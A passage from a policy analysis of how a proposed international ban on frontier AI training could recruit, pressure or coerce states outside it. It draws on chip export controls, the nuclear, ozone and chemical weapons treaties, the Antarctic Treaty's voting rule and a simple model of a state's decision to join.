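If the leaders halt development, followers have less to copy. The nearest evidence concerns patents. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared fields affected by American technology restrictions with unaffected fields. In the affected fields, American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent, while applications by Chinese and other foreign inventors did not fall significantly. Restrictions can therefore reduce one flow of knowledge, but patent filings are a poor guide to what AI developers learn from each other's papers and models. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) also questions the assumption that Chinese inventors need American science. A halt might slow a follower less than its past copying suggests.

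Outsiders would also have fewer chips, which is the point the MIRI team relies on most. It claims that a coalition that controls chips can make unsanctioned frontier training "infeasible" anywhere. That may become true for new chips, but existing chips still make such training possible. If 18 percent of the world's roughly 17 million H100-equivalents are outside the United States and China, other countries hold about 3 million. One percent of those, running at half capacity, could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 75 days. The claim therefore depends on recruiting the states with large stocks of chips, as the MIRI team recommends, and it fails for a treaty that admits only the United States and China.

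Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion that treaty members could deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. But he warned that within a few years, developing superintelligence might take too few resources to monitor.

A halt could also reduce the pressure to race. Abecassis and colleagues argue for a joint project partly because the leading states may achieve economic and military breakthroughs that others can't match. If the leading states stopped, others would have much less reason to fear this. But a state outside the treaty would have to believe they had stopped, and without access to inspection reports, it would have less reason to believe this than a member would.

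Exclusion would probably slow development in a state with few chips. In a near-frontier state with its own data centres, it could either slow or speed development, because the state would have less to copy but would gain recruits, customers and a chance to lead.

### Nuclear suppliers outside the clubs

The Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group are two clubs in which states coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) calls exporters in these clubs first-tier suppliers and all other exporters second-tier suppliers. It describes how some second-tier states began trading with one another. The paper relies on open sources, which include many unnamed officials.

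Their central example is a barter between Pakistan and North Korea. North Korea reportedly provided plans for its Nodong missile from as early as 1993, and Pakistan tested its own version in April 1998. That year, Pakistan's Khan Research Laboratory reportedly began supplying blueprints and parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Pakistan was short of hard currency, and North Korea wanted a new route to bomb material because a 1994 agreement with the United States had frozen its plutonium production.

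Braun and Chyba warned that such "proliferation rings" would help states build a bomb sooner and, unless checked, eventually make export controls irrelevant. Their prediction has proved too strong so far. Iran, North Korea and Libya probably saved little time, because blueprints and components don't convey the practical skill needed to make centrifuges work. Much of the trade also passed through a few hubs, which other governments could target.

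Braun and Chyba attribute these states' demand for nuclear weapons to regional security and national prestige, among other things. Exclusion from the clubs did not create that demand, but it helped determine how the states pursued the weapons, since each had something the other could not easily buy from the first tier. Braun and Chyba think the freeze on plutonium similarly led North Korea to accelerate its work on uranium. A limit on training compute might likewise lead a determined state to put more effort into algorithms.

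Nuclear controls moderately resemble a training ban. Both rely on denying scarce inputs, but a ring of countries outside the treaty needs members that can make those inputs, and few countries outside the existing supply chain can make advanced AI chips. China could become such a supplier if it stayed out. AI models would also be easier to share than centrifuges, because a copy works as well as the original for anyone with the chips to run it.

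### Earning a vote in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 makes some members' votes depend on their activity in the field it governs. Any UN member may join. The twelve original signatories always have a vote, but a state that joined later has one only while it conducts "substantial research activity" in Antarctica, such as setting up a station or sending an expedition.

The timing suggests that some governments built stations partly to qualify for a vote. Poland opened its Arctowski station in February 1977 and gained a vote that July. China opened its Great Wall station in February 1985 and gained one that October. Guo Kun, a member of China's delegation to a 1983 treaty meeting, later recalled that the chairman sent delegates without a vote out of the room when decisions were due. He said he resolved not to return until China had a station, and he then led the expedition that built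 it.

One delegate's memory and a sequence of dates do not prove what most governments wanted. Some also had scientific, territorial or commercial reasons to go, and Brazil and India gained their votes in 1983 through expeditions, before either had a permanent station. The timing helps to separate the rule's effect from these other motives. Thirteen of today's voting states qualified between 1981 and 1990, and only three more did in the next three decades. The rule stayed the same throughout, but a vote was worth more while members were negotiating over mining in Antarctica, from 1982 to 1988, than after they agreed to ban it in 1991. The rule probably encouraged states to build stations mainly when a vote seemed valuable.

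A vote on who may train the most powerful AI systems would be very valuable, so the incentive to qualify for one could be strong. It would also be more harmful than in Antarctica, where states qualify through mostly harmless research that the Antarctic Treaty is meant to promote, because a capability test would reward the activity the AI treaty is meant to stop. A ban that bound every state would prevent governments from qualifying by training these systems, but they could still accumulate chips if the test counted them.

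The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has a similar rule. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that 13 of the 35 seats on the agency's board go to states with advanced nuclear technology. A state can earn one of these seats through civilian work that inspectors can monitor, without building a bomb. An AI treaty could similarly reward skill in safety research or inspection. The Netherlands gained its Antarctic vote in 1990 without a station of its own, which suggests that members can choose to accept a less wasteful qualification.

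### Chip controls and Chinese industry

American chip controls are the closest existing case to the hardware denial that a training ban would require. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has published three papers with different judgements of their effect. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls mainly accelerated the use of Chinese equipment. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes initial disruption, with price rises and job losses, alongside an all-out state effort to become self-sufficient. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* discusses China's rise in solar panels and electric cars and warns against using anecdotes to decide what would have happened without controls.

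Two recent studies try to estimate that missing comparison for individual firms. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 American rule that restricted exports with military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then removed 18. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported products still on the list with firms that had imported only the removed ones.

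Imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5 percent relative to the comparison group, and imports from the whole world by 55.4 percent, so other suppliers did not fill the gap. Research spending rose by 49.1 percent and patent applications by 41.3 percent. Among Chinese suppliers of the controlled products, related patent applications rose by 361 percent, but this was only an extra 0.07 applications per firm each year, from a base of about 0.02.

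These results are suggestive, though some are fragile. When Liu and colleagues match each affected firm with a similar one, the rise in patents remains statistically significant but the rise in research spending does not. They also had to infer earlier supplier relationships from 2014 tax records. Patents measure attempts to invent things, and the study does not show whether the extra research made firms more productive.

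*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examines a more recent tool, the Entity List, which names foreign firms that need a licence to receive American technology. The study compares 149 listed firms with similar firms not yet on the list. Listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, total assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent on average, but had no significant effect on solvency. The sample includes only firms that reported at least three years of data after listing, so it favours survivors. The study also cannot show whether listed firms moved business to new, unlisted companies.

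The two findings are compatible, since a firm that loses its suppliers can shrink and still put more effort into replacing them. Neither study measures how many advanced chips China makes. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* cites an estimate that the production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. Chinese output could still be growing if Nvidia's is growing faster.

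Chinese developers also adapted by using their chips more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Scarcity may have encouraged this, although every developer has reason to use less compute. The controls may also have made monitoring harder. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that they made Chinese owners more secretive about their supercomputers, but it found little effect on its own coverage.

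The controls probably caused more Chinese research and more demand for Chinese equipment. The evidence does not show that China can now train more powerful systems than it could have with unlimited access to American chips, and the small share of production suggests the opposite for now. The long run is still a concern for treaty drafters, because a domestic industry can outlast the restriction that encouraged it. When the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China’s local production push* (2026) predicted that China's push for domestic production would continue.

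US export controls restrict the same hardware as a training ban would, but China could not regain access to chips by agreeing to stop frontier training. This puts it in the position of a state that was not invited to join a treaty. American developers also kept advancing, so Chinese developers had to keep improving to catch up. A ban that offered chips for permitted uses and halted the leading developers would weaken both motives for developing independently.

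### The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled the models for everyone, so allied governments that had not refused anything lost access to frontier AI overnight.

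The European Commission responded that such measures should not discriminate against partners and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers disagreed about what that meant. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts and trade pressure. Dada's *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* proposes doing both, with a coalition of middle powers to bargain for access.

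Official plans grew in the following months. In its cybersecurity plan of 7 July, the European Commission acknowledged that companies outside the European Union develop most frontier capabilities (Sevenard and Cook, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, 2026). That month it invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", backed by €10 billion of public money (The National, *'Don't be a spectator'*, 2026). In November the EU's technology chief announced plans for a fund of up to €50 billion for AI, quantum computing and other critical technologies (Daily Sabah, *EU earmarks close to $55 billion for AI, quantum with new fund*).

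This programme predates the restriction. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues had already described five planned gigafactories and warned that foreign suppliers could cut Europe off. The restriction made that warning concrete and probably strengthened political support for spending, but the sequence of announcements does not show how much of the increase it caused. The announced plans may also not be fully carried out.

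Businesses seem to have reacted less. Francesca Musiani of the French research centre CNRS told Raconteur that most European firms put performance and productivity ahead of full sovereignty (*Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*). However, Raconteur's examples of firms choosing American cloud providers date from May, so they do not show how firms responded to an order in June. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the EU had access by September. That access removed some of the immediate pressure.

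The case resembles exclusion from a treaty in that capable allies learned that another government could decide what they were allowed to use. But the allies lost access to a product, while the leading companies remained free to build better ones. Under a ban, an outsider would have less to fear from future models, but could still lose access to existing ones.

In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, called for pacing frontier models, as Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported. In November she warned that relying on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others" and said that the gigafactories would let companies train advanced models in Europe, according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. A government that holds both views might well accept limits on frontier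 training if it helped set them. If the leading states agreed on a ban without the EU, they would strengthen the EU's case for building the gigafactories and leave it free to use them for frontier training.

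## How members can treat states that stay outside

A government deciding whether to join a training ban compares what it would get inside the treaty with what it would get outside. Members can change both. They can help a new member pay for inspections or share computing power with it, and they can refuse to sell chips to a state that stays out, or impose sanctions on it. How much pressure they need depends on how much that state could gain while everyone else follows the ban.

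### When joining pays

A simple model posted on an online forum in August 2026 sets out what goes into the decision. Its author has no formal training in game theory or computer science and calls the numbers illustrative, so only the structure deserves much weight. The model describes an AI developer that can join a set of international rules or stay out, and it sets the value of staying out at zero. Joining pays if

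*V*₀ + Δ*V*·*c* − *C* − *pF* > 0.

Coverage, *c*, is the share of the world's frontier training capacity that is inside the treaty and verified. Membership is worth *V*₀ when coverage is zero and Δ*V* more when it is complete. Following the rules reduces that value by *C*. Even an honest member runs a small risk, *p*, of losing *F* because inspectors wrongly accuse it.

With *V*₀ = 0, Δ*V* = 0.8, *C* = 0.2 and *pF* = 0.088, a developer gains from joining only if coverage is above 0.36. At lower coverage, it would take on all the disadvantages of restraint while most of its rivals kept training.

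Harsh penalties for cheating can keep honest developers from joining. In one example, an honest member has a 6 percent chance of being punished, compared with 50 percent for a secret cheat. At 60 percent coverage, the penalty *F* must be above 1.02 to deter cheating but below 4.67 to keep joining worthwhile. Better inspections lower the minimum and raise the maximum, because they catch more cheats and lead to fewer false accusations against honest members.

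### What an outsider gains when others stop

A state outside a training ban would rarely get exactly zero. Members might penalise it, and it might take the lead while they held back. The posted model includes neither effect, but it is easy to extend. Let *T* be the penalty for staying out, and let *B*·*c* be the outsider's prize, which grows as more of its rivals stop. A state then joins if

*V*₀ + Δ*V*·*c* − *C* − *pF* > *B*·*c* − *T*.

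If there is no prize, a penalty of 0.1 lowers the coverage at which joining becomes worthwhile from 0.36 to 0.23. Members could get the same result by paying 0.1 of the state's compliance costs, since a subsidy and a penalty of equal size have the same effect on the inequality.

The prize can reverse the effect of coverage. This table gives the smallest penalty that makes joining pay, with the other values unchanged.

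| Size of prize | Coverage 0.3 | Coverage 0.6 | Coverage 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B* = 0 | 0.05 | none | none |
| *B* = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| *B* = 1 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

When *B* is 1, each rival that stops raises the value of staying out more than it raises the value of joining, because an outsider then has fewer competitors. The last capable state may therefore be the hardest to recruit, even though it faces the largest coalition.

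These numbers are also invented, and the prize may not grow in proportion to coverage. A larger coalition probably also controls more of the chip supply, which reduces an outsider's chance of winning the prize. If that halves *B*, the pattern reverses again and each new member makes the next one easier to recruit. Whether the remaining states want to join a ban could therefore depend on how well its members control chips.

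A state that members refuse to admit cannot choose to join. Members can still discourage it from training dangerous AI, but only with a penalty that they lift when it stops. If they penalize it equally whether or not it trains, the penalty gives it no reason to refrain.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024) proposed using access to chips to bring states under common rules in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier training and monitor whether governments applied them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply. A state that later met the standard could buy chips again. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply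 with international safeguards.

The agreement would initially need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would start with a registry of advanced chips, which Belfield thinks could work with reports from as few as six companies. They would then record who holds each chip, so that the last holder would have to answer for a missing one, and add random audits. Eventually, features built into the chips could help with enforcement. For example, a chip's response time to a signal could prove its location, or the chip could stop working unless someone regularly renewed an electronic certificate.

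Belfield's condition concerns how a state regulates AI, so a country could meet it whether or not it has frontier developers. The plan is therefore more open than capability-limited membership, but it is less ambitious than a ban because members with good enough safeguards could continue frontier training. Members of a ban could use the same mechanism, but the reward for joining would be smaller because they could offer chips only for permitted uses.

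China is the obvious difficulty. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. He argues that his plan would still treat China better than existing export controls do, because it would offer a way to regain access. That offer would mean little if the allies also decided whether China's regulation was good enough.

Belfield concedes that denying chips encourages smuggling, domestic chip production and research into training with less compute. In 2024 he considered smuggling small and insignificant. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, which makes his judgement look too optimistic.

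Smuggling matters more when the ban sets a lower limit. A thousand smuggled H100s, running at half capacity, would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days but would need more than six years to reach 10^26. Refusing to sell chips could therefore keep a small outsider below 10^26 FLOP for a long time, but it would be much less useful for enforcing a limit of 10^24, which the MIRI draft sets.

Belfield also argues that states cannot easily stockpile advanced chips, because each new generation soon makes the last uncompetitive. This is a good argument during a race, but once the leaders have halted, an outsider no longer needs to keep up with them, and an old chip performs as many operations a second as it did when new. Scher and colleagues make the related point that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's total. Chips eventually wear out,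 but a government that expected a ban could buy several years' supply during the negotiations.

### The MIRI draft's measures against non-parties

The MIRI draft would restrict far more trade than Belfield's proposal, which would control only about one chip in 400,000. Under the draft, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties. They could sell non-parties other advanced chips only if the treaty's technical body authorised and tracked the sale. The draft defines an advanced chip as one made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which covers the processors in most smartphones. An outside state with no interest in frontier training would barely notice Belfield's restrictions but might find those in the MIRI draft expensive.

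Non-parties could still rent AI chips through the cloud from data centres inside member states, where inspectors could check that the chips were not being used for banned training. Scher and colleagues say that members could also forbid such rentals, or cut non-parties off from AI models. This would put more pressure on outsiders, but it would also give them a stronger reason to build their own data centres, which inspectors could not enter, so members would probably do better to keep renting to them.

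The MIRI Technical Governance Team would add a ban on importing AI services developed by companies in non-party states. It would also restrict those states' access to raw materials for the AI supply chain. If these measures failed, members could move to sanctions and finally to force.

| Measure | What members need | Whom it can reach | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing chips and chipmaking equipment | Every supplier of at least one essential input | States that import their chips | Smuggling, existing stocks, home production |
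| Restricting cloud access | Checks on who is renting | States with few chips of their own | Data centres in other non-parties |
| Banning imports of AI services | A large share of the world market | Companies that sell abroad | Military projects, hidden use of AI |
| Sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans | The target's main trading partners | States that depend on trade | Governments willing to bear the cost |
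| Sabotage, seizure and military strikes | Knowledge of where the chips are | Weaker states with large data centres | Small clusters, algorithms, nuclear-armed states |

Sanctions have a mixed record against determined governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. A government that expected superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance might put up with similar sanctions, especially if it needed only a few more years to build the system.

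Force would work against fewer targets than the draft's wording suggests. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. An air strike can destroy a data centre but not knowledge of a better training method. Attacking a state with nuclear weapons would also be extraordinarily dangerous. If France stayed outside, its near-frontier developer would make it one of the most important outsiders, but its nuclear weapons would make the threat of force least credible against it.

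The draft limits the use of force. Members must have credible evidence, act proportionately and, outside emergencies, try other measures first. They must publicly explain each operation and say what would end it, and they may not use force to seize territory or change a government. The Executive Council then reviews each operation.

But any member can act before that review. The Council decides by consensus, so it presumably could not condemn an American or Chinese operation without that country's agreement. Under a further clause, members should not retaliate against each other for operations that follow the rules. A member that had promised to defend the target would then have to choose between its alliance and the treaty.

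### What brought countries into the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known treaty that restricted trade with outsiders and gained almost universal membership. It is a useful test of whether such restrictions help, though its members also had other inducements to offer.

UNEP's *Article 4* required parties to stop importing the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties in January 1990 and exporting them to non-parties in January 1993. The parties later extended the import ban to products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A state that stayed out therefore risked losing its supplies and its customers.

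The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) cites South Korea as perhaps the most important example. Korean factories made 36 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals the country consumed in 1989 and 52 percent a year later, so the country could probably have become self-sufficient. But its electronics industry exported $13.5 billion of goods in 1989, and the Protocol threatened its access to American and European markets. South Korea joined in 1992.

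India and China made clear that they would join only if richer countries helped to pay for the change. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund, initially worth $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with another $80 million to cover India and China's accession. Membership then grew quickly, reaching 163 countries by 1997.

The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effect of the trade restrictions from that of the funding. Poorer countries also had ten extra years to comply, and chemical companies were already developing substitutes. The OECD does find that the restrictions reinforced themselves, because every country that joined shrank the market outside and so increased the cost of staying out for the rest.

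The same mechanism could offset the growing prize for staying outside a training ban. If the penalty for staying out is 0.6·*c* instead of a fixed amount, with *B* = 1 and the other values as before, joining is the better choice once coverage is above 0.72. Higher coverage then makes joining more attractive, but members would still need another way to reach 72 percent. The ozone treaty's fund helped raise coverage by bringing in two countries with nearly 40 percent of the world's population.

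South Korea faced an easier choice than a near-frontier state would. Its government had to weigh a chemical industry against a much larger export business, and staying out would not have given it a decisive military advantage. Trade pressure is most likely to work on a government that wants AI for commercial reasons. The MIRI team makes a similar assumption when it says that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States or China.

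From 1993, the ozone rules barred a party from subtracting its exports to non-parties when it calculated its own consumption. Those exports therefore used up part of its allowance, which gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join. An AI treaty that capped each member's chip production could usefully apply the same principle to chips sold to non-members.

The parties also considered banning imports of goods, such as electronics, that were made with ozone-depleting chemicals but no longer contained any. In 1993 an expert panel advised against it, because customs officers would have found such goods very hard to detect and the benefit would have been small. A ban on AI services would face a similar problem. Members could block a foreign chatbot, but they could rarely tell whether a foreign company had used a prohibited model to design a drug or write its software.

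### Chemical weapons and the states that wanted them

The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits trade with states that have not joined. Since it came into force in 1997, it has barred members from transferring the most dangerous listed chemicals to non-parties. In 2000 it extended the ban to a second list, which includes chemicals with industrial uses. For a third list, with wider commercial uses, an exporter needs a certificate from the buyer's government stating what the chemicals are for.

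More than 190 states have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its limits on trade with non-members probably helped persuade countries with large chemical industries to join. American manufacturers, for example, supported ratification partly because they feared losing exports. But most governments also had little wish to own chemical weapons, so the trade limits were not the only reason so many joined.

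The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions did not persuade some of the states that caused the most concern to join. Egypt and North Korea never signed, and Israel signed but did not ratify. Syria joined only in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes, and international inspectors later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again after joining. The restrictions probably made chemical weapons programmes harder to run, but they didn't make those governments want to give them up. A ban on frontier AI training could run into the same problem, and it could tolerate less failure.

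### A blacklist that banks enforce

The Financial Action Task Force sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, but it assesses the laws of countries worldwide and publishes lists of those that fall short. In 2000 and 2001 it listed 23 jurisdictions as uncooperative, none of them members at the time. They changed their rules, and by October 2006 it had removed them all from the list. Russia, one of the first jurisdictions listed, became a member in 2003.

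The political scientist Julia Morse, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), attributes the power of such lists largely to private markets. Banks and investors may cut back business with a listed country because they see the listing as a sign of risk, so the task force does not have to order any bank to act. According to a UCLA summary of her later book, domestic banks that lose foreign business press their own government for new laws, and compliance improves substantially.

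In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) report results that, like some earlier findings, cast doubt on the market mechanism. Their conference paper is unfinished, and its alternative explanations are preliminary. For example, governments might change their laws because a listing embarrasses them, even if investors hardly react. The lists could then still be effective, but it would be less safe to assume that an AI blacklist would make companies withdraw.

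If Morse is right, a list of states that permitted dangerous training could put some of the same pressure on them as formal sanctions. Cloud companies, insurers and lenders might avoid data centres in those states, and local technology companies might lobby for inspections. Members would have to do little themselves. The list would work best on a country like Malaysia, whose data centres depend on foreign tenants. It would have the least effect on a state that paid for its own chips and kept them for a military programme. Iran and North Korea have spent many years on the Financial Action Task Force's blacklist without meeting its demands.

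The task force also shows that a small group can change the laws of states that have no vote in it. A listed country can get off the list by meeting the standard, even if it never becomes a member. A treaty with few members would need a similar way off its list, or the list would only record which states it had excluded.

### Coercing states that never agreed

A state outside the institution could object that the members had no right to make rules for it. This is a strong legal argument, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties confirms that a treaty binds only states that consent to it.

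The objection is stronger against some measures than others. Governments can generally decide what to export and whom to admit unless they have promised otherwise, for example in a trade agreement. Freezing another state's assets is harder to justify, because international law usually permits this only in response to a legal breach. Using force is harder still to justify. The UN Charter allows it with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

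The MIRI draft relies on self-defence, arguing that superintelligence could cause harm so quickly and on such a scale that states may have to act before anyone builds it. Some lawyers accept force against an imminent attack, but applying that idea to a training run that might produce a dangerous system months later would extend it considerably. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, it also said it was defending itself against a future weapon. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the strike.

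Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the sanctions, sabotage and air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. But both countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iraq was also under Security Council orders to disarm. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. The examples therefore support the claim that powerful states will punish a member they distrust more strongly than the claim that they may use force against a state that never accepted the rules.

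The moral reply to the objection is that, if an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill people everywhere, an outsider's training run endangers people in member states, who have not consented to it either. A government's right to run its own affairs does not normally include a right to impose a serious risk of death on its neighbours. On this view, the members are protecting themselves and do not need the outsider's consent, just as a town does not need a factory owner's consent to stop him from poisoning its water.

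The argument from common danger is a good one for stopping a project that is likely to be catastrophic, but it supports less than the MIRI draft allows. The draft presumes that anyone who trains above its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, and it appears to apply this presumption to non-parties too. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit of 10^24 FLOP below the level at which they expect current methods to become dangerous. States can reasonably accept such a safety margin for themselves, but an outsider that exceeded the limit might be doing nothing that the members considered dangerous. Members would therefore need further evidence of a threat before the argument could justify an attack.

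A state that stays outside might also honestly disagree about the risk. A court can hear both sides of a dispute between a town and a factory, but under the draft, the United States and China would judge a case in which they had an interest, because stopping a third country would also protect their lead. Requiring an independent technical finding before any use of force would make the decision fairer, but it would take time that members might not have.

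The objection is strongest when the members have refused to let a state join. They could still justify stopping a dangerous project there, but they would find it much harder to justify denying chips to a state that had offered to follow every rule.

The Montreal Protocol exempts non-parties that behave like parties from its trade restrictions. Its members may trade with such a state if they find that it fully complies with the controls and has submitted data to prove it. Duncan Brack found that negotiators later disagreed about whether the restrictions were mainly meant to recruit members or to stop industries from moving abroad. A state that complies without joining defeats the first aim but not the second. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions (2023)* describes such conditional trade restrictions as one of the most common ways treaties deal with non-parties.

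The MIRI draft itself needs such an exception. Scher and colleagues expect Taiwan to follow the treaty without formally joining, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepting international nuclear inspections. But the draft reserves advanced chip production for parties and sets a presumption against selling chipmaking equipment to anyone else. Read literally, these rules would cut off the Taiwanese factories that make most of the world's AI chips. If the parties made an exception for Taiwan, they would have little reason to refuse one to any other state that accepted the same limits and inspections.

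## Binding every state while a few decide

The main alternative to capability-limited membership is for all states to accept the ban, with a state's capability affecting only how many votes it has, how closely inspectors watch it or how much it pays. Under the MIRI draft, for example, Taiwan would probably follow rules it had no vote on, and almost every other government that joined would be in a similar position.

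### The price of an early promise

A state gives up very little by promising not to exceed a compute threshold it cannot reach. Lesotho, for example, has no company that would have to cancel a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A promise by Lesotho now to forbid such runs would still bind it if cheaper chips and better algorithms later brought them within reach. Under capability-limited membership, the members would ask for that promise only once Lesotho had the capability, when it would have much more to give up.

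States give up more by making this promise when the threshold is as low as the MIRI draft's, because even a small state could afford to train a model that reaches it. A Bulgarian laboratory that wanted to train another model with about 10^23 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

Even a state far below the threshold gives up a future option. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of being able to train frontier systems in ten years, and that the ability would then be worth $50 billion to it. Discounted at 5 percent a year, the option is worth about $3 billion today. The government could reasonably ask for something in return, though less if the treaty let it withdraw later. If members waited until the state had the capability, the same promise could cost them up to $50 billion. These numbers are invented, but an early promise is cheaper whenever the capability is distant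 and uncertain.

The state might ask for money, chips or access to existing models. Members would prefer to give access, because they could run the models in their own monitored data centres. The state might prefer chips, because a supplier can cut off access overnight, as European users of Anthropic's models learned in June 2026. Putting the chips in a monitored facility on the state's territory would be a compromise, but the state could still expel the inspectors and keep the hardware.

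### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, is the best-known exchange of this kind. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets inspectors check its nuclear material.

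In return, Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties that can share equipment, materials and knowledge to do so. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

Because the Non-Proliferation Treaty fixed its cutoff date in the past, no test after 1966 could make a country a nuclear-weapon state under its terms. India's 1974 explosion therefore did not qualify it. The Antarctic Treaty set no cutoff date, which gave governments a reason to build stations. If an AI treaty must reserve votes for capable states, it could use a date before negotiations began, so that no state could gain a vote by starting a training programme. The drawback is that the list of voting states would soon stop reflecting which states are capable.

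The nuclear-weapon states have only partly kept their promises. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because the United States and Russia cut theirs, but all five still have nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning them altogether, partly out of frustration with this record.

Sharing technology also carried a risk. India was not a party, but the plutonium for its 1974 device came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to begin weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) argues instead that energy programmes also make a weapons effort easier to detect and the state more vulnerable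 to sanctions. Both effects could apply to AI chips, since a state that accepted them would have more hardware to misuse and more to lose if suppliers stopped repairing and replacing it.

A training ban would distribute duties more fairly than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, because the United States and China would have to stop training too. But their companies would keep the models they had already trained, and the MIRI draft would forbid anyone else to train equivalents. India has consistently argued that AI governance must not freeze the capability gap, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). A ban that applied equally to everyone could still freeze that gap, which strengthens the case for sharing existing models with states that promise not to build their own.

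### Who stayed out, and whether joining mattered

About 190 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel, which have nuclear weapons, have not. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

India later obtained much of what members had received for their restraint. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, which let it import civilian nuclear technology while keeping its weapons. Supporters of the exemption argued that it brought more Indian reactors under inspection. But if the members of an AI ban made a similar exception for a large outsider, other states might conclude that they would do better to stay out and bargain later.

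Six states built nuclear weapons in the 25 years before the treaty came into force, and only four have in the more than 50 years since. One of the four, South Africa, dismantled its bombs before joining in 1991. This slowdown is encouraging, but American pressure and security guarantees may explain much of it. Governments that do not want nuclear weapons are the most willing to promise not to build them, so members might build them less often than non-members even if the treaty had no effect.

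Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this. They used each state's record with other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to join this one, and adjusted for that when comparing members with non-members. States that had ratified the treaty were still substantially less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

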